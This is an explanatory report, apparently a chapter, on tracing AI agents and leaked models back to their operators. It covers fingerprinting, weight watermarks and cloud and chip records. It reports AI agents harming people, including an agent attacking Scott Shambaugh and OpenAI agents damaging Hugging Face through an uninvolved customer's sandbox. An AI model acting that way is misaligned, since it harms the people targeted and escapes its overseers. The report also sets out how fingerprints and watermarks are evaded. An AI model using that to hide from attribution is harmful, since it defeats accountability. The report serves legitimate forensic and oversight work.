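| Method | What it compares | AUC | AUC on fine-tuned models | Derivatives found at 1% false matches |
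|---|---|---|---|---|
| HonestAGI's measure | Spread of parameters by layer | 0.995 | 0.981 | 99.2% |
| HuRef | Combined parameter grids | 0.994 | 0.984 | 94.3% |
| REEF | Internal activations | 0.896 | 0.843 | 63.4% |
| Model Equality Testing | Distribution of answers | 0.654 | 0.505 | 35.6% |
| LLMmap | Answers to chosen questions | 0.632 | 0.535 | 25.3% |
| TRAP | Answers to prompts tuned on the source model | 0.712 | 0.619 | 22.7% |

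Model provenance testing also works from answers, and works better with good comparison models. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the suspect model thousands of short random prompts and record the first token of each answer. They do the same with the possible parent and with a set of control models known not to be the parent. The similarity between two models is the share of prompts on which their first tokens match. If the suspect matches the possible parent significantly more often than it matches every control, the test classifies it as a descendant.

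The test was run on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters each, using 3,000 prompts per model. It found 80 to 90% of the true parent-child pairs, and 90 to 95% of the pairs it reported were correct. Choosing the most revealing prompts reduced the number needed to 500. Using more prompts found more true pairs but also raised the share of reported pairs that were false, because the test began to detect models that had only been trained on similar data.

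With only four randomly chosen control models, the share of correct reports fell to 55% on a set of general-purpose models and below 10% on a more varied set that included medical and coding models. Medical models agree with each other more than with general-purpose ones, so general-purpose controls make an unrelated medical model look like a parent. HonestAGI's test had a similar weakness because it included too few outside models to show how much unrelated models normally resemble each other.

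More recent methods try to get more information from each answer. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) repeats each query 20 times, 200 queries in all, to estimate how the model's output responds to small changes in the input. *Stemma* (2026) is designed for an investigator who controls the suspected source model and can see its probabilities for each next token, but gets only text from the suspect model. That would suit a case where the agent probably runs on a known open-weight model. Stemma and provenance testing both assume that whoever runs the suspect model doesn't know the specific prompts and hasn't prepared for them.

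### Retraining, hidden instructions and mixtures

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, is cheap and common. It has little effect on identifying a model by comparing parameters, but it makes most tests based on the model's answers little better than guessing. This matters in criminal cases because a locally run model with its refusals removed is usually a modified version of a published one. Police can probably identify the original model if they seize the machine, but may not be able to if they can only talk to the agent.

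Hidden instructions, called system prompts, weaken fingerprinting less than fine-tuning does. On LeaFBench, LLMmap's AUC was between 0.65 and 0.68 for models with system prompts, against 0.535 for fine-tuned ones. These scores are still poor, and an operator who wants to hide a model can do more to disguise it. Shao and colleagues describe work in which a second model disguised the first by rephrasing its answers, and other work that bypassed fingerprints taken from answers with little loss of quality.

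A system built from several models has no single fingerprint. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, switched between models from several providers, so its eight answers to LLMmap's questions might have come from three different models. The classifier would then assign one name to a mixture. An investigator could classify each answer separately, but each result would rest on one question instead of eight. A developer can also merge two models' parameters into one model. On LeaFBench, merging hardly affected HonestAGI's measure, while LLMmap's AUC for merged models was 0.579.

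### Text the investigator did not ask for

Questioning a model helps identify it only while the agent is still answering. Investigators can send questions to a scam chatbot or an agent that reads its messages, although 500 random prompts would look suspicious in a romance scam. After a break-in, they usually have only the commands, a few notes and perhaps a blog post that the agent left behind.

Investigators can look for habits of wording in the text an agent left behind. Pasquini et al. and Shao et al. describe earlier research in which the frequency of words, short phrases and grammatical patterns distinguished machine writing from human writing and one model family from another. But an investigator cannot choose the topic of text that already exists. LLMmap works because its questions bring out differences between models, whereas a command that copies a file looks much the same whichever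 model wrote it. The operator's instructions about style also change the wording, and nobody can rerun the agent under neutral conditions to correct for them. Error rates from tests with chosen questions are therefore a very poor guide to how reliably leftover text identifies a model.

Shao and colleagues mention one signal that doesn't depend on wording, which is the time between tokens as a model sends its answer over an encrypted connection. Rephrasing the text afterwards wouldn't change those timings. But someone has to record the connection as the answer is sent, and the victim usually sees only the finished post or command.

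### What a match is worth

A fingerprint is class evidence. It identifies a model or a family of models, which may have millions of users. Its weight against a particular suspect depends on how many other people could have used the same model and how often the test is wrong.

Suppose a suspect is known to use a certain model, and a test identifies it as the model behind the agent in an attack. The table gives the likelihood ratio of that result for two methods, using their accuracy figures from LeaFBench and two invented values for the share of other possible attackers who use the model, 30% and one in 10,000.

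| Test | Ratio if 30% of others use the model | Ratio if 1 in 10,000 use it |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 3.3 | 10,000 |
| HonestAGI's measure (99.2% found, 1% false) | 3.3 | 98 |
| LLMmap (25.3% found, 1% false) | 3.1 | 25 |

For a popular model, a test's accuracy hardly matters once there is a match. Even a match from a perfect test multiplies the odds that the suspect is responsible by only 3.3, because so many other people use the model. If the suspect was one of 1,000 equally likely people, the probability rises from 0.1% to 0.33%. LLMmap gives nearly the same ratio, although it would miss three out of four true matches. For a rare model, the test's false matches limit the ratio. A 1% false-match rate caps it at 100 however rare the model is, and HonestAGI's measure comes close, at 98.

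A match is more useful for deciding where to look next. If the fingerprint belongs to a commercial model, the investigator knows which provider to ask for session logs. Asking one provider to search for a canary, instead of ten of the same size, would also cut the false hits to about a tenth. If the fingerprint belongs to an open-weight model, there may be no provider to ask, though a company may have hosted the model for the operator.

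A fingerprint match would reveal most about the operator when few people can run the model. Only OpenAI should have been able to run the internal model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so recognising it would have nearly identified the operator. But a fingerprint has to be compared with a sample from the model, and nobody outside OpenAI had one. At best, an outsider might have noticed a resemblance to OpenAI's public models, which anyone with an account can use.

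## Watermarks in model weights

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted an unfamiliar language model, miqu-1-70b, on Hugging Face. An anonymous user shared the link on 4chan the same day. The model did unusually well on public tests, and some people guessed that the French company Mistral had leaked it on purpose. A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He called the leaked copy "quantised (and watermarked)", according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*.

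A weight watermark is a hidden signal that a model's maker writes into its parameters. Quantising a model means storing its parameters with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware.

In his statement, Mensch did not explain what the watermark was, whether each customer had a different one, or whether Mistral used it to find the source. If each customer's copy had its own mark, the mark would have identified the customer but not the employee, unless each employee had a separate copy. Mistral therefore probably identified the employee in another way, perhaps by asking the customer. If every copy had the same mark, it would have shown only that the model was Mistral's. Mistral also had a reason to mention a watermark even if it hadn't helped find the source, because doing so might deter other customers from leaking. Nobody outside the company had much occasion to test the claim. The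 Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Mistral apparently had no plans to have the files removed.

### Writing a mark and reading it back

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, described what they believed was the first watermark for a neural network. It works like this:

1. The maker chooses a string of bits, b, and a secret matrix of random numbers, X, with one row for each bit.
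2. It picks one layer of the network and averages that layer's parameters across its filters, which gives a shorter list of numbers, w.
3. To read a bit, it multiplies each number in that bit's row of X by the matching number in w and adds up the products. A negative total means 0, and any other total means 1.
4. While training the network, it adds a penalty for bits that read wrongly or only just correctly.

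The training then minimises

ordinary error + λ × penalty, where penalty = −Σ [b ln y + (1 − b) ln(1 − y)] and y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

The sum runs over all the bits, and λ sets the weight of the watermark penalty relative to the loss on the network's main task. Uchida and colleagues used 0.01. Suppose w is (0.2, −0.5, 0.1) and a row of X is (1, 1, −2). The total is 0.2 − 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.5, which is negative, so the bit is read as 0. If the bit should be 1, the penalty is 0.97, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the total. At a total of 3, the penalty is only 0.05.

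Training can usually teach a large network both its task and the watermark because the network has many more parameters than the task needs. An image-recognition network with a 256-bit watermark misclassified 7.97% of test pictures, compared with 8.04% without one.

To identify which recipient leaked a model, its maker has to give each recipient a different watermark. Uchida and colleagues suggested fine-tuning the finished model separately for each one, which would be expensive for a large language model with thousands of customers.

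*Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to watermark a model without additional training. The neurons in a layer have no natural order, so the maker can shuffle them, and their connections to match, without changing what the model computes, apart from rounding, which changed 0.2% of the model's predicted words. For each block of the network, the maker prepares 256 possible orders, and the choice of one encodes one byte. A LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters has 32 layers, so at two bytes per layer it holds a 64-byte mark. Writing the mark took 3.5 seconds. To read it, the maker tries all 256 orders on each block of the original and keeps the one closest to the leaked copy.

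But a recipient who knows the method can shuffle the model again, also without reducing its quality. Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that the maker would then still recognise an unauthorised copy but could not identify who leaked it. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) lists reordering, rescaling and a more general matrix transformation as the main attacks of this kind.

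A third method makes a model behave differently only when the model receives a secret phrase. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) presents this method for models that send each word fragment to a few of many internal "experts". Each secret phrase steers the model towards one of four experts, and the choice of expert encodes one of four symbols, so sixteen phrases give a 16-symbol code. The maker trains 64 small add-on modules once, one for each symbol in each position, and then builds each licensee's copy by merging in the 16 that spell its code. With intact copies, the method identified the right licensee every time, even among 10,000. Without access to the weights, Liu and colleagues recovered the whole code for 234 of 240 copies by sending each running model 128 questions and reading only its text.

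### Marks that appear in text

To detect the marks described so far, investigators need either the model's file or a running model they can query, and after an incident they often have neither. A mark detectable in the model's ordinary output would help in many more cases.

Providers can watermark text as the model generates it. Raschka's *Claude text watermarking* describes a system in which a secret key and the preceding words influence the choice among several likely next words. This works on the provider's servers, but someone who downloads a model can run it without this step, so the watermark for a downloadable model has to be in the weights.

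Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, add a small amount of random noise to one layer and keep the noise as the key. To test a text, the maker works out how each parameter in that layer would have to change to make the text more probable. If the marked model wrote the text, these changes tend to point the same way as the noise. The score is

score = (noise · changes) ÷ (σ × length of changes)

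where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up, and σ is the typical size of the noise. If the text has nothing to do with the key, the score follows a standard bell curve whoever wrote the text. A score of 3 or more would then occur about once in 740 texts.

That guarantee is valuable when the result may be used to accuse somebody. The test needs the key and the model's weights, but it works almost as well when the maker doesn't know the prompt. It works better on long texts and worse on predictable ones, so it suits a long abusive blog post much better than a hacking agent's commands.

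*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) instead alters the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into probabilities for the next word. The change makes certain words slightly more probable, depending on the context. The test compares how probable the text is under the marked model and under the original. It detects more texts than GaussMark, but it has no valid p-value, because ordinary text scores differently depending on who or what wrote it. The maker has to set a threshold from examples, and it may be wrong for kinds of writing the examples lack. The maker must also keep the original weights secret, so the method cannot protect a model that is already public.

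If the maker posts one marked model for everyone, the mark identifies the model but is no better than a fingerprint at identifying the user. The maker can trace a suspect text to a particular recipient only by marking each recipient's copy with a different key and testing the text against every key.

### How often an innocent recipient matches

Testing many recipients raises the chance of accusing the wrong one. Suppose each recipient's copy has a random 32-bit mark, and the maker accepts a match on at least 28 bits because the leaker may have damaged a few. The number of 32-bit strings that differ from a given mark in at most four places is

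1 + 32 + 496 + 4,960 + 35,960 = 41,449

out of about 4.29 billion possible strings. An unrelated mark therefore passes by chance about once in 100,000 comparisons. If the maker compares a leaked copy with the marks of 1,000 recipients, the chance that at least one innocent recipient passes is about 1%. With 10,000 recipients it is about 9%.

If the leaker's own mark is intact, it also matches, usually more closely than an innocent party's mark. The main risk of blaming the wrong party arises when somebody has destroyed the leaker's mark, because the only match may then be to an innocent party.

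A stricter rule reduces false matches but misses more damaged marks. The last column assumes that later changes to the model flip each bit with 10% probability.

| Rule | Chance that one of 1,000 innocent recipients matches | True mark still found |
|---|---|---|
| 28 of 32 bits | 1 in 104 | 79% |
| 30 of 32 bits | 1 in 8,100 | 37% |
| 56 of 64 bits | 1 in 3.6 million | 81% |

Longer marks are better on both counts. Fernandez and colleagues calculate a p-value in the same way, and for a 64-byte mark, a match on only 8 bytes gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁸.

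The count has to include every comparison the maker runs. A maker that checked 10,000 unrelated models on a public site against 1,000 marks of 32 bits would make 10 million comparisons, and about 97 would pass the 28-bit rule by chance. Likewise, if a maker gave 1,000 recipients different GaussMark keys and accepted any result with a p-value below 0.001, it should expect one innocent match per text. To reduce the chance of any innocent match to 1%, it would need a p-value threshold of about 0.00001, or a score of about 4.3.

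The calculation also assumes that the marks are random and unrelated. Recipients could defeat simple marks by pooling their copies and averaging the parameters, so Liu and colleagues use codes designed to expose such groups. With the 16-symbol code and 1,000 licensees, they identified every member of groups of up to eight. With 10,000 licensees the limit was five, and with an eight-symbol code it was zero. When the evidence fits several groups, the maker is supposed to accuse nobody. These codes make some symbols more common than others in each position. Two licensees would therefore agree on about half their symbols by chance instead of a quarter, which makes a false match more likely than the simple calculation suggests.

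### Survival after changes to the model

Users often change a model after downloading it. They quantise it, prune it (set its least important parameters to zero), or fine-tune it, usually with no thought of the watermark. Bakshi and colleagues measured how many 200-token texts from a marked Llama-2-7B their test still detected, with the threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked texts:

| What happened | OpenStamp | GaussMark |
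|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.8% | 84.6% |
| Quantised to 8 bits | 100% | 84.2% |
| Quantised to 4 bits | 100% | 85.4% |
| Fine-tuned to follow instructions, then wrote news-like text | 100% | 77.5% |
| Fine-tuned to follow instructions, then answered instructions | 69.9% | 30.1% |
| Another model paraphrased the text | 90.7% | 55.0% |

Quantising the model barely weakened the watermark, and fine-tuning weakened it mainly in the type of text the model was fine-tuned to write. People usually fine-tune a model for the task they want it to do, so the answers to instructions are the better guide to an incident.

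A separate group, Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), got worse results with OpenStamp in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*. It still detected 85.6% to 94.8% of texts after 8-bit quantisation or the removal of 30% of the parameters, but after a short fine-tuning run (500 steps) it detected 28.8% of texts from Llama-2-7B and 11.6% from Mistral-7B. The texts were only 64 tokens long, which probably explains part of why the results were worse, and the fine-tuning used web text instead of instructions.

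Shekhar and colleagues found no false positives among 500 texts from each unmarked model, which is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%. They tested only text from the original model, not text by people or other models.

Marks that the maker reads from the weights are more durable. In Liu and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning left at least 98% of the symbols readable, but it lasted only 300 steps with two examples each. How much of a mark survives can also depend on how the maker reads it. Removing the quarter of the experts that a model used least cut the readable symbols to between 68.8% and 76.6% when the maker watched which experts the model chose. The maker could still recover every symbol by examining the parameters directly, even with half the experts removed.

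Tests of other methods from 2026 show a similar pattern. *EmbTracker* (2026), which marks copies for organisations that train a model together, reports that its marks are robust to moderate pruning, in tests that removed up to 60% of the parameters. In *VertMark* (2026), 4-bit quantisation substantially weakened the watermark check in several settings, though it also badly damaged the text-generating models. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* reports that an older approach, which teaches a model to give odd answers to a few secret questions, often fails after fine-tuning or quantisation. The paper proposes spreading a statistical signal through every answer in a chosen domain, such as French.

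Distillation, which means training a new model on another model's output, is the hardest change for a watermark to survive, because the new model contains none of the old parameters. A mark in the text can pass to the new model if the new model learns the same preferences. Bakshi and colleagues included a model trained on another model's marked text in their comparison, and detected 98.6% of its output when it was based on Llama-2-7B. That training was meant to transfer the mark, so an ordinary copier's model might keep less of it. *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its mark, which is inside the model, also survives distillation. *How To Catch a Distilled Model*, a forum post, proposes hidden signatures designed to survive distillation. If such marks work, a match no longer shows that someone copied the marked model's weights, because the new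 model may only have been trained on text the marked model wrote.

The published tests mostly use small models and changes that ordinary users make. An operator who wants to remove a mark can do more, and the BOSSAI operator's models had already been modified to remove their refusals. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a model came from somewhere else.

### Forged marks and who marked first

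Uchida and colleagues' method depends on a matrix that the person claiming ownership supplies. A dishonest claimant could take someone else's published model, construct a matrix that extracts the claimant's name from its weights, and pretend to have held that matrix in secret all along. GaussMark has a similar weakness, because its p-value is valid only if the maker chose the noise independently of the text. The simplest safeguard is for the maker to deposit its keys and its list of marks with a neutral party before releasing any copies. The court can then tell when the keys and list existed, and the maker cannot change the list later.

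Someone can also add a second mark to a model that already has one. In Uchida and colleagues' preliminary tests, a second 256-bit mark corrupted 30.9% of the first mark's bits in the smallest of three layers, but only 0.4% in the largest. Both marks may then be readable, and the weights don't show which came first. The original maker should be able to produce an earlier copy without the second mark, while the later claimant would have trouble producing one without the first.

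Marking each recipient's copy creates another opening for a false flag. A recipient could frame a rival by stealing the rival's copy and leaking it, without forging anything. The maker could frame any customer more easily, because it holds every mark and can build a copy with that customer's mark. An accused customer could raise this possibility in its defence, and the people who first suspected Mistral of leaking its own model had a similar idea. A neutral party could help with this too, by recording which copy the maker delivered to whom and confirming that the maker kept no duplicate.

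### Which copy escaped

Liu and colleagues point out that proving a model belongs to a company does not identify the licensee who leaked it. A different mark in each recipient's copy makes it possible to tell whose copy leaked, but not whether the recipient leaked it deliberately, lost it to a thief or gave it to a contractor. To find that out, investigators need the recipient's records of who had access to the file.

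A watermark can identify the customer whose copy of a model leaked without identifying who used the model. Suppose somebody had used miqu-1-70b to run a fraud in March 2024, and Mistral had been able to read a customer's mark in it. The mark would have identified the customer whose employee leaked the files, but anyone could have downloaded them from Hugging Face since 28 January. If the fraud had happened a month before the leak, the mark would have been strong evidence against the customer or someone with access to its copy. After the leak, its likelihood ratio for the customer over anyone else who had downloaded the files would have been about 1. Investigators would have had to find the machine on which the fraudster ran the model.

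## Records kept by computing providers

A watermark or fingerprint can identify the model behind an attack, but investigators still have to find the machine that ran it. An operator without suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and rent a computer with AI chips by the hour. In that case no model provider has a session log, and the cloud company that rented out the machine holds the main outside records.

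### What a cloud company can see

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, used cloud companies' privacy policies and conversations with some of them to list what the companies collect:

| Record | Examples | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card, network addresses, device identifiers | Much of it |
| Billing data | Type of machine, hours of use | Hardly at all |
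| Data-centre measurements | Power use, traffic between machines | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Chip measurements (some companies only) | How busy each chip and its memory are | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code and data | The customer's programs and files | Companies don't normally collect it |

Cloud companies also meter the data that enters and leaves their networks. They normally have no copy of an agent's prompts and answers, because these count as customer data.

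Cloud companies access customer data only with permission, to keep their systems running, or when the law compels them, so police may be able to get a copy of the disk from the machine a customer rented. If the agent ran on software such as OpenClaw, the disk could contain the agent's session records and the operator's chat account. But a customer can delete the machine as soon as the attack is over. Some customers also use confidential computing, in which the hardware shields a running program and its data so that even the cloud company can't read them.

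Chip measurements roughly indicate what work a machine was doing. Heim and colleagues cite experiments in which software told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. The experiments mostly used jobs the researchers had run themselves, so real customers' jobs would probably be harder to classify. Knowing that a customer ran a language model is also only class evidence, because many people rent these machines for that purpose.

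### From an address to an account

Suppose an agent breaks into a clinic's server between 22:10 and 05:40 one night. The clinic's log shows the network address the commands came from, and a public register shows that the address belongs to a cloud company. Police get a court order and ask the company which customer had the address during those hours. They have to specify the time because cloud companies reassign addresses.

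The company finds an account that rented a machine with one AI chip from 22:02 to 05:55. Its traffic records show a connection to the clinic that lasted as long as the break-in and carried about as much data as the clinic lost. This is strong evidence of which machine attacked the clinic, but the account details could lead to several kinds of people:

| Name on the account | What police ask for next | How the trail can end |
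|---|---|---|
| A real business | Login times and addresses | Someone had hijacked the machine |
| A reseller | The reseller's own customer records | The reseller is abroad, or never checked |
| The owner of a stolen card | Device identifiers, and other accounts that share them | The thief used a new device and a disguised connection |

The customer named in a provider's records may not be responsible for an attack, because someone else may have hijacked the customer's sandbox or opened the account with a stolen card. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face worked from a sandbox that an uninvolved customer was renting from Modal. When a thief opens an account with a stolen card, the name is the victim's, but the device is the one the thief used. If the same device identifier appears on an older account with a different card, that account may be the thief's own.

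Billing data can also show that the model ran somewhere else. If the rented machine had no AI chip, it was probably only relaying commands, and its traffic records should show a second connection to the address that sent them. Investigators can then request the same records from whoever owns that address.

If the agent reached the clinic through Tor, the clinic's log would not show the agent's cloud address. The cloud company could search by time instead, but timing is weak evidence. If the company rented out 20,000 machines that night, and one in 500 matched the attack's start and end equally well, about 40 would match by chance.

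### Resellers and foreign companies

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) describes how attackers rent American servers, carry out an attack and quickly move to replacements. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not track their customers' identities, so a court order may produce few records. Commenters told the bureau that cloud companies had no standard set of questions for new customers, though they normally required an email address and a payment method.

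Even when records exist, investigators can have trouble obtaining them across national borders. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American company stores abroad, but the law of the country where the data is stored may conflict with the demand. An attacker can also choose a cloud company in a country that rarely helps foreign police.

### Rules on identifying customers

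The bureau published a proposed rule on 29 January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. It would also have required them to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

The rule appears never to have taken effect. AGORA's database entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the AI reporting duty, but the identity checks came from a separate 2021 order.

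In the clinic case, the rule would have helped most if a foreign operator had rented machines through a reseller. It would not have covered American customers, and some commenters expected skilled attackers to get around the checks. The i2Coalition, an industry group, argued in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that cloud companies should be able to rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. Its position is understandable because the companies can't see inside the machines they rent out, but an attacker would submit a false certification.

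The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires data centres to investigate whether companies or people from China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes own or control their customers. The aim is to stop companies from those countries renting chips abroad that they couldn't import. The bureau had held in 2009 and 2014 that providing cloud computing power was not subject to export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

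The new rule applies to bulk users. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 16,000. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, far more than the one chip the clinic's attacker rented.

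Heim and colleagues also focus on the largest customers. They propose that cloud companies keep records, verify identities, classify large jobs and cut off customers who break the rules. One purpose of the records is attribution after an incident. The companies would keep detailed records confidential unless they were needed for enforcement or a court case. The case study is the revoked 2023 order, which set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training one model. An H100 running at full speed for a week performs about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of that threshold.

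### Logging the weights on a chip

Cloud records can show that a chip was busy, but not which model it was running. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips log this themselves, so that governments could check whether anyone had trained a large model in breach of a law or treaty. The scheme has five steps:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. If the moments were predictable, the owner could load false weights just beforehand.
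2. The firmware computes a hash of the copy, a short code that would almost certainly change if any of the weights did. It saves the hash where only the firmware can write, and sends the copy to the chip owner's storage.
3. The owner keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data in order, the settings and a series of saved versions of the model.
4. Governments maintain a directory of who owns each chip, starting at the factory. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes.
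5. For each hash, the owner has to supply the matching weights and transcript. Both sides rerun short segments of the training on sealed computers that they both trust, and check that the results agree with the saved versions.

Shavit estimates that about 230 inspectors could cover ten million chips worldwide and have a 90% chance of detecting a training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

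Attribution needs a simpler version, because investigators want to know which model was running, and its training matters little. Shavit notes that snapshots would also work for a model in use. In the clinic case, investigators would not have to pick chips at random, because the billing data leads to one machine. If the operator ran a published model unchanged, investigators could hash the same section of the published weights and check for a match. A fine-tuned copy would produce a different hash, so they would need the copied weights themselves to look for a fingerprint. That would require the cloud company to store its customers' models, which it normally avoids.

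The snapshots would also have to be far more frequent. If a chip takes f snapshots a day on average, the chance of at least one in t days is

1 − e^(−f × t)

Shavit's estimates assume one snapshot every ten days (f = 0.1). At that rate, the chance of taking at least one snapshot is 95% over a month of training, but only about 3% over the clinic attacker's eight-hour rental. Raising the eight-hour chance to 90% would take about seven snapshots a day, 70 times as many. Each snapshot briefly stops the chip.

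A snapshot identifies a model and a chip but not a person. It would be most useful for checking a customer's account, such as a claim that the machine was running only a translation model on the night of the incident.

The scheme is still a design. Nobody has a proven way to detect a forged transcript, and the firmware would need a reliable way to find the weights in memory. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were in use by 2023, and many lacked the security features the scheme requires.

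### Attestation and location checks

Shavit's scheme relies on hardware attestation, which some chips already support. The chip uses a secret key to sign a statement of which firmware it is running, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Someone with unlimited physical access to the chip can defeat this, but will usually leave damage that an inspector could find. Attestation therefore protects better against a dishonest customer, who never touches the rented chip, than against a dishonest cloud company.

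A chip can show roughly where it is by sending a signed reply to a server's request. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the server gets the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the request, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A slower reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because networks can also cause delays.

Governments want location checks on chips mainly to catch smugglers, the use that CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses. The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would make these checks compulsory for advanced chips, and in mid-November 2026 it was a candidate for inclusion in the Senate's annual defence bill. An industry association had called its requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could meet the requirements, according to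 Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported on 1 December that Nvidia will require some cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. The software confirms which Nvidia chips the companies have and where, so that the bureau can audit them. This could help police work out which country's courts to approach, but it doesn't identify the person renting the chip.

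| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it identify the clinic's attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| US customer identification rule | Apparently still a proposal | Possibly, if the customer was foreign |
| US remote-access rule | In force, open to comment until 19 January 2027 | No, one chip is far below the threshold |
| Heim and colleagues' oversight scheme | Research proposal | No, it concentrates on very large users |
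| Shavit's weight snapshots | Research proposal | No, only the model |
| Chip location checks | Nvidia requirement announced, US bill pending | No, only the chip's whereabouts |

### Models that run on a card at home

None of these records exist if the operator owns the hardware. The memory a model needs for its weights is roughly

number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

in bytes. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes 15 gigabytes. That fits on a high-end gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory and leaves some room for the text the model is working on. The largest open-weight models need many such cards, so an operator who wants the strongest ones may still have to rent or spend heavily.

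Shavit excludes gaming cards from the scheme and accepts that people can copy a model's weights undetectably once the model exists. He calls policing every personal computer "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". For an agent run on a personal computer, investigators therefore have to rely on ordinary evidence, such as the home internet provider's record of who had the IP address. If they find the right house, the computer there may hold the session records.

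### The privacy objection

Identity checks would make every honest customer give the cloud company personal documents that a thief could steal. Traffic records can reveal whom a business deals with, even if nobody reads the content. Governments might also use the records for other purposes. Heim and colleagues point out that the US government used its surveillance powers in 2022 to order access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts, and that Chinese law obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work.

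They mainly reply that the scheme would cover only a few very large customers and rely mostly on information that cloud companies already collect. These companies could keep the detailed records and release them only when the law required it, as banks and telephone companies do. Under Shavit's proposal, inspectors would see hashes and test results but never the training data or weights.

The first reply is convincing for companies training the largest models, but it doesn't help investigators find somebody who rents one chip for a night. A scheme that covered such customers would have to keep records on nearly everyone. Confidential computing involves a similar trade-off, because it could let customers prove facts about their work without exposing their data but could also stop a court from getting an attacker's files from the cloud company.

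A narrower rule would require cloud companies to keep the account and traffic records they already collect for a fixed period, and to release them only under a court order that specifies an address and a time. In the clinic case, such an order would expose one customer, whereas a canary search has to check every session in the time window. But the company would still be storing everyone's traffic records, and the order would be useless if the account was in a false name.
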